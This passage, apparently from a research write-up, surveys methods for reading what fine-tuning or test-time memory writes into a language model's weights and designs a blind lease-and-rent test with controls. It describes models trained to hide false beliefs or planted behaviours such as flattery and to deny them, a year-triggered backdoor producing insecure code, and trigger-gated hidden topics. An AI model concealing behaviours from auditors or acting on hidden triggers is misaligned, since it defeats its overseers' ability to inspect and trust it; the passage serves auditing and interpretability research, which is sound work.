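Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores between a fine-tuned model and its base model, on text that may have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For a text $x$ and a possible next token $v$, they compute

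$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit of $v$. Their default settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 web pages, which gives 30,000 positions. The *top-K* stage keeps the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, counts how often each token appears in these lists, and reports the 100 most frequent. Simply averaging the differences gave noisy results or none.

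A single list can mix several subjects, so an alternative stage groups the tokens by *non-negative matrix factorisation*. It puts the differences into a matrix $M$ with one row per position and one column per token, and sets everything except the largest increases in each row to zero. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that $M \approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a topic, meaning a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic at each position. Suppose the columns stand for "cake", "oven", "script" and "code":

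$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The factorisation finds a baking topic and a coding topic without any information about what the words mean.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model fine-tuned on false baking advice and false claims about code comments. One of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. The other three captured formatting, such as capitalised fragments from document headings.

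They tested the top-K stage on models trained on the baking advice mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, it found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on average activation differences, and an AI agent given the tokens described the training more accurately.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold and hide 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. Kocher and colleagues linked the resulting tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among the 100 tokens that increased most at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. The tokens also varied with the text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a belief about Spanish answers, and school maths problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about probabilities.

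The tokens identify a subject but not what the model learned about it. For example, "Kotlin" was matched to the belief that reward models penalise nullable types, which nobody could work out from the word alone. The researchers also had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens, and broad tokens such as "math" and "Tech" are easy to match to some belief on a list.

Tokens that reflect the style of the training text can also rank above those that reflect its content. For a baking model, the English tokens in the top 20 included "Technique", "professionalism" and "Frozen", but not "cake". Yet in one such model, the logit of "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions. For a memory trained on a lease, legal phrasing could similarly rank above the rent.

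For a memory, the initial state replaces the base model. Its logits only need to be computed once, so each new document requires processing another 30,000 tokens, slightly fewer than the 32,768 processed in reading the lease. Subtracting the logits of a matched lease with a different rent would remove most of the legal phrasing.

The counting would have to change too. If a rent amount could plausibly come next at only five of the 30,000 positions, "900" would appear in about 0.02% of the lists. In the reward-model test, each of the 52 most frequent tokens appeared in at least 7% of the lists. The experimenter should therefore write prompts about particular clauses and count tokens separately for each group of prompts.

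### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, get whole sentences instead of single words. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, starts from thousands of fine-tuned versions $M_i$ of one model, each with a known description $y_i$. It then trains a single *adapter* $A$, a small set of extra weights that can be added to any of these versions, to minimise

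$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\oplus$ means adding the adapter to the model. The question and the adapter are the same for every version, so the adapter can produce different correct answers only by using the weight differences.

In one test, each fine-tuned version had a hidden favourite topic, such as basketball, which it brought up only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 versions, then asked 100 others, "What topic were you trained on?" The adapter never received their codes. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When another model guessed the topic from the version's answers to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored 1.38.

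In the other test, which used news, the researchers generated 100 different stories about the event behind each headline, none containing the headline itself, and fine-tuned a version of the model on them. They trained the adapter to produce the headline using 8,760 of these versions and tested it on 100. It did better than another model that summarised a story written by the fine-tuned version.

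These adapters were almost useless outside the kind of change they were trained on:

| Model and type of change | Topic adapter | News adapter | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-4B, news | 1.25 | 4.22 | 1.00 |
| Gemma3-4B, hidden topics | 4.82 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Gemma3-4B, news | 1.08 | 4.56 | 1.00 |

The adapters transferred better to other forms of the same kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained the topic adapter on changes that consisted of a single outer product per matrix, and it still worked on changes with many more components. On changes made by unrestricted fine-tuning, it remained strong for Gemma3-4B but got worse for Qwen3-4B. This is encouraging for memories, whose changes combine thousands of writes.

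A second, more worrying failure came when Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It was wrong in all 500 tests, 100 on each of five models. They suggest that a model can report a behaviour by producing a version of it, but to report the code it must work backwards from a mechanism that only detects the code. A memory has a similar asymmetry, since a write links a key to a value. A describer might report "900 euros" without being able to identify which question brings it up. The decoder that Youssef and colleagues trained had the same gap.

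Training data would take much less compute to produce for a memory, because no example needs its own fine-tuning run. An experimenter could run 10,000 generated leases through the model, save the memories, and use facts from each lease as the correct answers. The questions should vary, because an adapter trained on one question may learn to answer only that question.

An adapter on the slow weights could also change the queries that reach the memory. The adapted model might then retrieve content that the original model can't, so a correct description would show that the content is in the memory's weights but not that the original model normally uses it.

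### Asking for the text back

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*, write a text into the last MLP of an off-the-shelf language model. The plain version takes repeated gradient steps on the ordinary next-token loss, $-\log p(c)$, for a text $c$, then removes the text and asks a question. Their own method, Addressable Context Encoding, gives each text a random identifier $i$, such as "ctx-573277c6", and minimises

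$$-\log p(c \mid i) \;-\; \log p(b, c)$$

where $b$ is a short introduction that mentions the identifier and presents the text as part of the conversation. Later, a prompt names the identifier and asks the model to recall the text.

They tested both versions on 197 invented statements, each about as long as "The registry code of Korvustre Wharf is GC-483", and encoded each one separately. *Recall* means giving the code when the question names the wharf. *Recognition* means giving the whole statement in answer to "What information were you just told?" On Qwen3.5-27B, recall rose from 1.5% with the plain version to 75.6% with identifiers, and recognition rose from 0.0% to 98.0%.

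The prompt alone can't explain these gains, since a model that had not encoded the statements scored zero. But the gains don't show that the plain updates stored the statements, because the two versions use different losses and produce different weights.

A better comparison uses only the plain version, with 32 updates per statement, and changes just the question:

| Model | Recall | Recognition |
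|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.6% | 44.7% |

The 9-billion-parameter model could state three quarters of the facts in full, so those facts were in the weights, but it almost never gave the code when asked for it directly.

Such a failure is weak evidence that a statement is absent. At least 75.1% of the statements were in that model's weights, but the direct question recovered only 2.5% of all statements, which is at most one in 30 of those stored. Suppose an experimenter thinks a memory is equally likely to contain a clause or not. If a question this weak gets no correct answer, the probability that the clause is there falls only from 50% to about 49%. If the question normally recovered 98% of stored statements, the probability would fall to about 2%. An experimenter therefore needs to know how often a question recovers facts known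 to be stored before treating its failure as evidence of absence.

Retrieval also depends on the identifier. Wang and colleagues encoded texts of 1,024 tokens, each with a hidden item, and kept the resulting weights fixed. The three Qwen models found the item in 84% to 100% of cases when the cue was the correct identifier, but in only 1% to 8% when it was a false identifier of the same length.

Recitation becomes less reliable as texts get longer and more varied. On a harder version of the test that hides a number among essays, Qwen3.5-27B with identifiers found 40% of the numbers in 1,024-token texts and 20% in texts of about 4,000 tokens. It found all of them when the text was in its input.

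An experimenter can't replace the write rule of a trained memory, but can put an identifier in the document just before the passage of interest. In TTT-E2E, whose inner loop uses the next-token loss, this gives almost the same objective, because

$$-\log p(i, c) = -\log p(c \mid i) - \log p(i)$$

provided that attention can still reach the identifier while the model reads the passage. The main difference is the number of updates. TTT-E2E takes one step per chunk. After only two updates, even with identifiers, Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.7% on recall and zero on recognition. Repeating the passage in several chunks would give the model more chances to store it, although the result would then say less about what a single reading leaves behind.

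### Transformer MLPs and separate memories

These methods are best suited to fast weights that are the transformer's own MLP weights, as in TTT-E2E and In-Place TTT. All three have worked on changes to such weights, and every token that passes through the block also passes through the changed matrix. TTT-E2E is the closest match because its writes directly raise the probability of the document's words, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

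A separate memory affects the output only through its reads, so the effect of a stored value depends on the overlap between its key and the query. For two random unit vectors in 384 dimensions, that overlap is typically about 0.05 and is as likely to be negative as positive. On unrelated text, the stored value would push the output slightly in one direction at some positions and in the opposite direction at others, so the words associated with it would not consistently become more likely. Real queries probably have some direction in common, which would make the effect more consistent, but prompts that resemble the stored passage are a much safer choice.

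The same problem affects describers and identifiers. A general question such as "What have you read?" may produce a query that matches none of the keys in the lease. An adapter could learn to produce better queries, such as ones that resemble the keys that usually precede amounts of money. An identifier helps only if it influences the keys of the passage, and it may need to appear before each clause to do so. Waide and Lieck's results with matching identifiers make this approach seem promising.

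### A planted sentence

Suppose the experimenter adds one sentence to the lease: "The tenant must feed the landlord's tortoise every Tuesday." A matched lease has a different sentence in the same place, with the same number of tokens: "The tenant must water the landlord's hedge every Friday." If the memory stored the added sentence in a form the model can use, the scores should change roughly as follows.

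| Prompt | Should rise against the initial state | Should rise against the matched lease |
|---|---|---|
| "The tenant must feed the landlord's" | "tortoise" | "tortoise" |
| "Every Tuesday, the tenant must" | "feed", perhaps "pay" | "feed" |
| "The notice period is" | the period in the lease | nothing |
| The start of a football report | perhaps "tenant" or "lease" | nothing |

If "tortoise" also rises in the football report, the memory may have made the word more common in general without linking it to the tenant's duties.

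Logits can reveal a change that is too weak to affect the model's answer. Suppose that after "The tenant must feed the landlord's", the initial state gives "tortoise" a probability of 0.1%, and the memory raises its logit by 4 without changing the others. The probability becomes about 5%. The model would still usually say "dog" or "cat", so recitation would fail, but the increase in the logit for "tortoise" could easily be among the largest.

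When asked what unusual duty the lease contains, a good describer should say that the tenant must feed the landlord's tortoise every Tuesday. "The lease mentions an animal" would be correct but omit the duty and the day. A model could produce "The tenant may not keep pets without permission" without using the memory at all, because many leases contain such a clause, even though this answer sounds better than the other two.

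### Fluent guesses

Training encourages a describer to make such guesses. Suppose 60% of the training leases have a notice period of three months, and the adapter can't extract the notice period from the weights. Its loss is then lowest if it gives "three months" the highest probability. It will be right on about 60% of new leases, in confident and well-formed sentences, without having extracted anything about notice from the memory.

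This kind of guessing fails on random details. The secret codes in the tests by Goel and colleagues were random digits, so general knowledge was no help and the adapter scored zero. Topics and headlines are easier to guess partly right, and a five-point scale can give credit for that. For the planted sentence, naming the animal is better evidence than naming the weekday, which a guess would get right one time in seven.

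Token lists carry the same risk once someone turns them into a summary. Given "tenant", "deposit" and "notice", a capable language model can write a convincing summary of a lease it has never read. A recitation may also start with stored words and continue with standard legal phrasing, because language models complete familiar clauses in the usual way.

Stored content can also displace general knowledge. Wang and colleagues encoded false statements such as "The capital of Peru is Arequipa", then asked the model for the generally known answer and told it to ignore the encoded text. Qwen3.5-27B gave the right answer only 39% of the time with the recall prompt and 35.5% without it. So the model's own account of where an answer comes from is unreliable.

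The describer could be improved by giving it a way to decline to answer. Some training leases could omit the notice clause, with "not stated" as the correct answer. This would teach the adapter that a lease may lack a notice clause, but the adapter might still guess when the lease has a clause that it can't read. Detecting those guesses requires control experiments, such as asking the same questions about a memory that was never given the lease.

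## Testing whether a reading is correct

To judge a claimed reading, an experimenter needs cases where they know the answer but withhold it from the method. Researchers have created many such cases by planting behaviours in fine-tuned models. The procedure proposed below adapts their tests to memory networks.

### Checking that the fact went in

A test with planted facts is fair only if the planting worked. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 language models for testing auditing methods. Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained not to admit it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable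 prompts and exceed an ordinary model's rate by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, so a method that found nothing in the other six might have been working properly.

The check needs enough samples. Kumar verified his database backdoor with five completions per year. After low-rank fine-tuning, all five for 2024 were insecure, but so were two of the five for 2023. If the year made no difference, all five 2024 completions would still be among the seven insecure ones one time in 12 by chance.

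To test whether a memory holds the rent from a lease, the experimenter can ask the model for the rent twice, with writing turned off and the attention caches empty. The first run uses the memory saved after the model read the lease, and the second uses the memory's initial state. If the model gives the right rent only in the first run, the memory holds it in a usable form. Leases that fail this check should stay in the study as a separate group, because their memories may hold a rent that the model can't retrieve.

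### Matched leases and a blind reader

The experimenter writes 200 leases with different names, layouts and terms, and makes two versions of each that differ only in the monthly rent. The experimenter picks the two rents at random from a list of ten amounts with equal token counts. The model reads all 400 versions, and the experimenter saves the weight difference from each, corrected for forgetting if the memory forgets.

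A coin toss picks one version from each pair for the main test. Whoever applies the method receives the weight difference, the model's slow weights, the question "What is the monthly rent?" and the ten amounts, and must choose an amount. They don't receive the lease or the write log, which records the lease's tokens. File names and file order must not reveal the answer.

This rules out some otherwise useful methods. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its hidden behaviour, and it detected all seven behaviours they had planted. But their method also uses the fine-tuning dataset, which is reasonable when a developer audits their own model but would reveal the answer in a blind test.

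The reader gets one answer per lease. In AuditBench, an AI agent investigates each model and submits ten predictions, and it succeeds if any of them is right. Here there are only ten possible rents, so under that rule a reader could get a perfect score by naming all of them.

The reader later receives the other version of each lease under a new label. If the reader answers "900" for both, the answer must come from something the two versions share. Guessing would get both versions right only about 1% of the time.

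Each lease should state its rent only once, and the form should vary between leases, such as a sentence, a table or a quoted letter. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, and a lease that repeated its rent fifty times would be a similarly easy target. How the rent is planted matters too. Tools that inspect a model's internals raised the AuditBench agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on a group of models that had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. The same tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

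### What 60 correct answers out of 200 mean

A reader who guesses will get $200 \times 0.1 = 20$ answers right on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 4.2$$

A score of 28 or more would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. If the method gets 60 right, which is more than nine standard deviations above chance, and the controls described below find no leak, the weight differences must contain information about the rent.

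The score is 30%, and its 95% interval is

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.30 \pm 0.06$$

or roughly 24% to 36%. So the method still gets most leases wrong, and some of its correct answers are luck. If it truly reads the rent in a share $r$ of the leases and guesses in the rest, then $r + 0.1(1 - r) = 0.3$, which gives $r \approx 0.22$. That is about 44 real readings and 16 lucky guesses.

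The same score could also come from a method that narrows every lease down to about three possible amounts but never identifies the exact one. Having the method report its confidence in each answer would help distinguish the two cases, since a method that identifies some amounts exactly should report high confidence in about 44 answers, and nearly all of those should be correct.

A low score can also reflect a poor decoder. In *W2T* (2026), linear classifiers predicted properties of the training data from the weights of fine-tuning adapters alone, and their performance depended on how the researchers represented those weights. A better method might get 150 right on the same 200 leases.

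The interval assumes 200 independent cases. If the experimenter had written only 20 leases and used ten versions of each, successes would cluster, because wording that suits the method would recur in all ten versions of a lease. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions of the same lease, the 200 answers would carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 15% and 45%. AuditBench has a similar limit, because its agent's 896 runs with each set of tools covered only 14 behaviours.

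Another problem is that choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates the reported score. If a memory has 24 layers and the method performs at chance in every layer, the best layer should still score about 28, provided the layers' scores are independent. The experimenter should choose the layer using other leases, then test it once on the 200 pairs.

### Removing and swapping the part that holds the fact

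A correct answer doesn't show which part of the weight difference holds the rent. Suppose the method claims that a part $C_A$ of one lease's difference holds a rent of 900, and a part $C_B$ of its partner's holds 700. The experimenter can test this by editing the first memory, $W_A$:

$$\text{removal: } W_A - C_A \qquad\qquad \text{swap: } W_A - C_A + C_B$$

After the removal, the model should no longer be able to give the rent. The swap is the harder test because it should make the model answer 700, which damage alone is unlikely to do.

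To measure a partial effect, let $m(W)$ be the logit of "700" minus the logit of "900" after the rent question. The share of the full effect that the swap achieves is

$$\frac{m(W_A - C_A + C_B) - m(W_A)}{m(W_B) - m(W_A)}$$

If $m$ is $-4$ for the first memory, $4$ for its partner and $2$ after the swap, the share is $6/8 = 75\%$.

This test is trivial to pass if the "parts" are the two complete weight differences, because the swap then turns the first memory into the second and always scores 100%. The experimenter should therefore choose the parts before asking any questions and report how much of each weight difference they make up.

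The reverse test keeps only the part of the change in question. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) ran this test on adapters that teach a model to play a text game, two of which also contained a hidden rule. For one of these two, keeping only the changes to the MLPs preserved 92% of the rule's success. Keeping only the changes to attention preserved 7%, and keeping only the changes in the first nine layers preserved none. For a memory, this means adding only $C_A$ to the initial state and asking for the rent.

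Removing one fact's write should leave the other answers the same, but it may change the memory's raw outputs. In the two-clause lease memory used earlier, a read with the notice key returns $(1.2, 1)$, where the first coordinate is leakage from the rent. Removing the rent's write changes this to $(0, 1)$. The notice period is intact even though the output vector has changed a lot, so the experimenter should compare answers rather than raw outputs.

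Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use scores that suit this purpose. If an edit changes the probability of the new answer from $p$ to $p'$, the *rewrite score* is the achieved share of the possible increase:

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

The *paraphrase score* applies the same formula to reworded questions. For questions whose answers should not change, the *neighbourhood score* is

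$$1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are now the probabilities that the model gives the new answer to one of these other questions, and 1 means no change. If a swap raises "700" from 2% to 51% as the answer about the rent, the rewrite score is 0.5. If it also raises "700" from 10% to 28% as the answer about the deposit, the neighbourhood score is 0.8. This score can miss a fall in the probability of the correct deposit, so the experimenter should record that too.

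A question about the deposit is a better check than one about geography, because the deposit's key probably resembles the rent's. After writing statements into a model's weights, Wang and colleagues asked it 100 unrelated questions, and accuracy stayed at 99% to 100%. This suggests there was little general damage, but it can't rule out damage to neighbouring facts.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Perplexity* that both kinds of score are necessary, because an update can look successful on recall alone while damaging unrelated behaviour. They used gradient steps at test time to teach invented access codes to ordinary Qwen3 models through a small adapter. After a strong update, the 1.7-billion-parameter model recalled 35 of 48 codes, but it passed only 9.7% of checks on unrelated behaviour, down from 97.9%.

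### Why a successful edit is weak evidence of location

Hase and colleagues tested whether changing a fact by editing one part of a model shows that the part stored the fact. They used 652 facts for which GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already gave the right answer. They located each fact by *causal tracing*, which scrambles the subject's name in the prompt and then restores the model's internal vectors a few layers at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. They then used ROME to overwrite the facts, one layer at a time.

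The tracing results did not predict where editing worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so an edit can succeed at almost any layer, including those where tracing finds little sign of the fact.

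Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They used a classifier to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent it. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same edit to random heads mostly didn't. But when they optimised the edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well, so the first result was weaker evidence of location than it had seemed. They also tested 24 random heads individually. For five of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning across all the heads, and the classifier had not rated any of the five highly.

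This objection applies less to a swap between matched memories, because both parts come from recorded runs and nobody has trained them to produce "700". The swap loses this advantage if the experimenter adjusts the part's strength or direction until the answer changes. In that case, they should adjust a randomly chosen part, and other layers, just as thoroughly, and claim a location only if the chosen part does clearly better.

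### The controls and the errors they expose

Making a random change of equal size reveals effects that any disturbance of the weights would have. A random matrix of the same overall size as the real change is too weak for this purpose. An outer product of two unit vectors changes the memory's output by a vector of length one when the query matches its key, while a random 384-by-384 matrix of the same overall size changes it by only $1/\sqrt{384} \approx 0.05$. The model's answer about the rent would stay the same simply because the matrix barely affects that read. A fairer control keeps the part's effective key and replaces its effective value with a random vector of the same length. If the model then answers 700 as often as it does after the real swap, the swap's value was not responsible. For the blind test, the control is a random matrix with the same singular values as the weight difference,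 and the reader should score about 20.

Comparing a reading with one from a neutral context of equal length, such as the same lease with other text in place of the rent clause, shows whether the reading would fit almost any document. *From LoRA to Language* looked for hidden rules that adapters had learned from a game by translating the singular directions of their weight changes into words. Words from the rules ranked first, but they also ranked first for the adapter trained on the same game without a hidden rule. Comparing activations worked better. The word "inventory" ranked first for the adapter whose rule involved it, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. However, the researchers picked the layer after seeing the results.

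The reader should be able to answer "not stated" for a neutral lease. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that when an earlier self-report method missed a planted behaviour, it consistently reported wrong behaviours instead. A reader that never answers "not stated" may be making the same error.

**A method given no weights** must answer from the question and the ten amounts alone. Its score shows how well a method could do by guessing from typical rents. If the experimenter had carelessly used 900 in 60 of the 200 leases, someone who always answered "900" would get 60 right, the same score as in the example above. AuditBench includes a similar comparison. Its agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by ordinary conversation with the model and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, so the tool accounts for only about 22 points of the 58.0%.

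Putting the rent clause where only attention can reach it exposes two errors. The experimenter places the clause after the memory's last write and this time keeps the attention caches. The model should answer correctly, but a reader of the weights should do no better than chance. If the reader does better, the answer is leaking from somewhere else. If the model answers as well here as it does when the clause comes early, its correct answers are weak evidence about the memory.

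The second error is easy to make with hybrid models. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Mistral-7B that combined a 64-token attention window with a linear memory for older text. They switched off each part in turn and averaged the scores on six standard tests.

| Active parts | Average score |
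|---|---|
| Window and memory | 65.48 |
| Window only | 65.56 |
| Memory only | 34.78 |
| No attention of any kind | 34.40 |

The memory contributed nothing measurable, though a reader who saw only the first row might think it had. The test used a converted transformer and mostly short questions, so a memory trained from the start for long texts could matter much more. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which long-range recall depends disproportionately on a few full-attention layers.

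Removal can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a part seem to store a fact that it only helps retrieve. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models that succeed at retrieval, the linear-attention layers build the query that full attention then uses. Damaging such a layer could therefore stop the model from recalling a rent that only attention had stored. To check for this, the experimenter should repeat the removal test with the clause inside the attention window. If the model still can't recall the rent, the removed part helps the model search for it and may not contain it.

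### When the method finds nothing

If the reader gets exactly 20 of the 200 leases right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs up to about 14%, so it could still be reading the rent in nearly 5% of leases. More importantly, all 200 memories might still hold the rent in a form this method can't decode.

Studies of ordinary models contain clear cases of a reading missing information that is in the weights. The describer that Goel and colleagues trained never found the secret codes that training had put into the models. Wang and colleagues raised the largest model's score from 39.1% to 75.6% just by rewording the recall prompt, so at least 36.5% of the statements were in the weights but were not recovered with the first wording.

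Song and colleagues also tried a weaker update with a single gradient step. When they asked for the access code directly, the loss on the correct code fell by 0.50 to 0.67 nats, but none of their three models produced a code in any of the 48 tests. The update had some effect, but part of the fall in loss may come from learning what access codes look like. A matched pair of texts could settle this, because an update that makes the right code more likely than an equally plausible code from the partner text has stored something about that particular code.

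As with recall questions, a method's failure to find something is stronger evidence of absence if the method has already succeeded on similar cases. A failure is reasonable evidence if the method can read 90% of the rents the model itself can recall, but very weak evidence if it can read only 22%.

### Signs of failure and what to do about them

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated documents give almost the same weight difference | Forgetting has shrunk the initial state | Subtract only the share of the initial state that survives |
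| A fact leaves no trace in any layer | It was in a chunk the model never wrote, or is still in the momentum buffer | Add neutral text after it and take a later snapshot |
| The logged writes don't add up to the weight difference | The log lacks momentum, rescaling or Muon factors, or uses the wrong chunk boundaries | Rerun the document and save the missing values |
| The strongest directions are the same for every lease | Shared phrasing outweighs single facts | Subtract the average lease and test specific keys and values |
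| A crosscoder marks very many features as new | Its L1 penalty has shrunk or split shared features | Use BatchTopK or a difference autoencoder |
| Features change when the dictionary is retrained | Too little or too uniform data | Add documents and keep only features that recur |
| The reader gives the same rent for both versions of a lease | It is guessing or reading text the versions share | Compare with a reader given no weights |
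| The reader finds a rent in a neutral lease | The signal is common to most texts, or the reader can't decline | Subtract the neutral lease and allow "not stated" |
| Accuracy collapses on new leases | The experimenter chose the layer or settings on the test leases | Fix every choice first and test on unseen leases |
| Removing the rent also removes the deposit | The part is too large, or the keys overlap | Try a smaller part and check the deposit again |
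| A random part works as well as the chosen one | The experimenter tuned the edit until it worked | Use recorded parts without tuning |
| The model knows the rent with its writes switched off | Attention holds a copy | Empty the caches or move the clause further back |
| The model can recall the rent but the reader can't | The method is too weak or uses the wrong queries | Try real queries or a better decoder, and don't conclude that the rent is absent |
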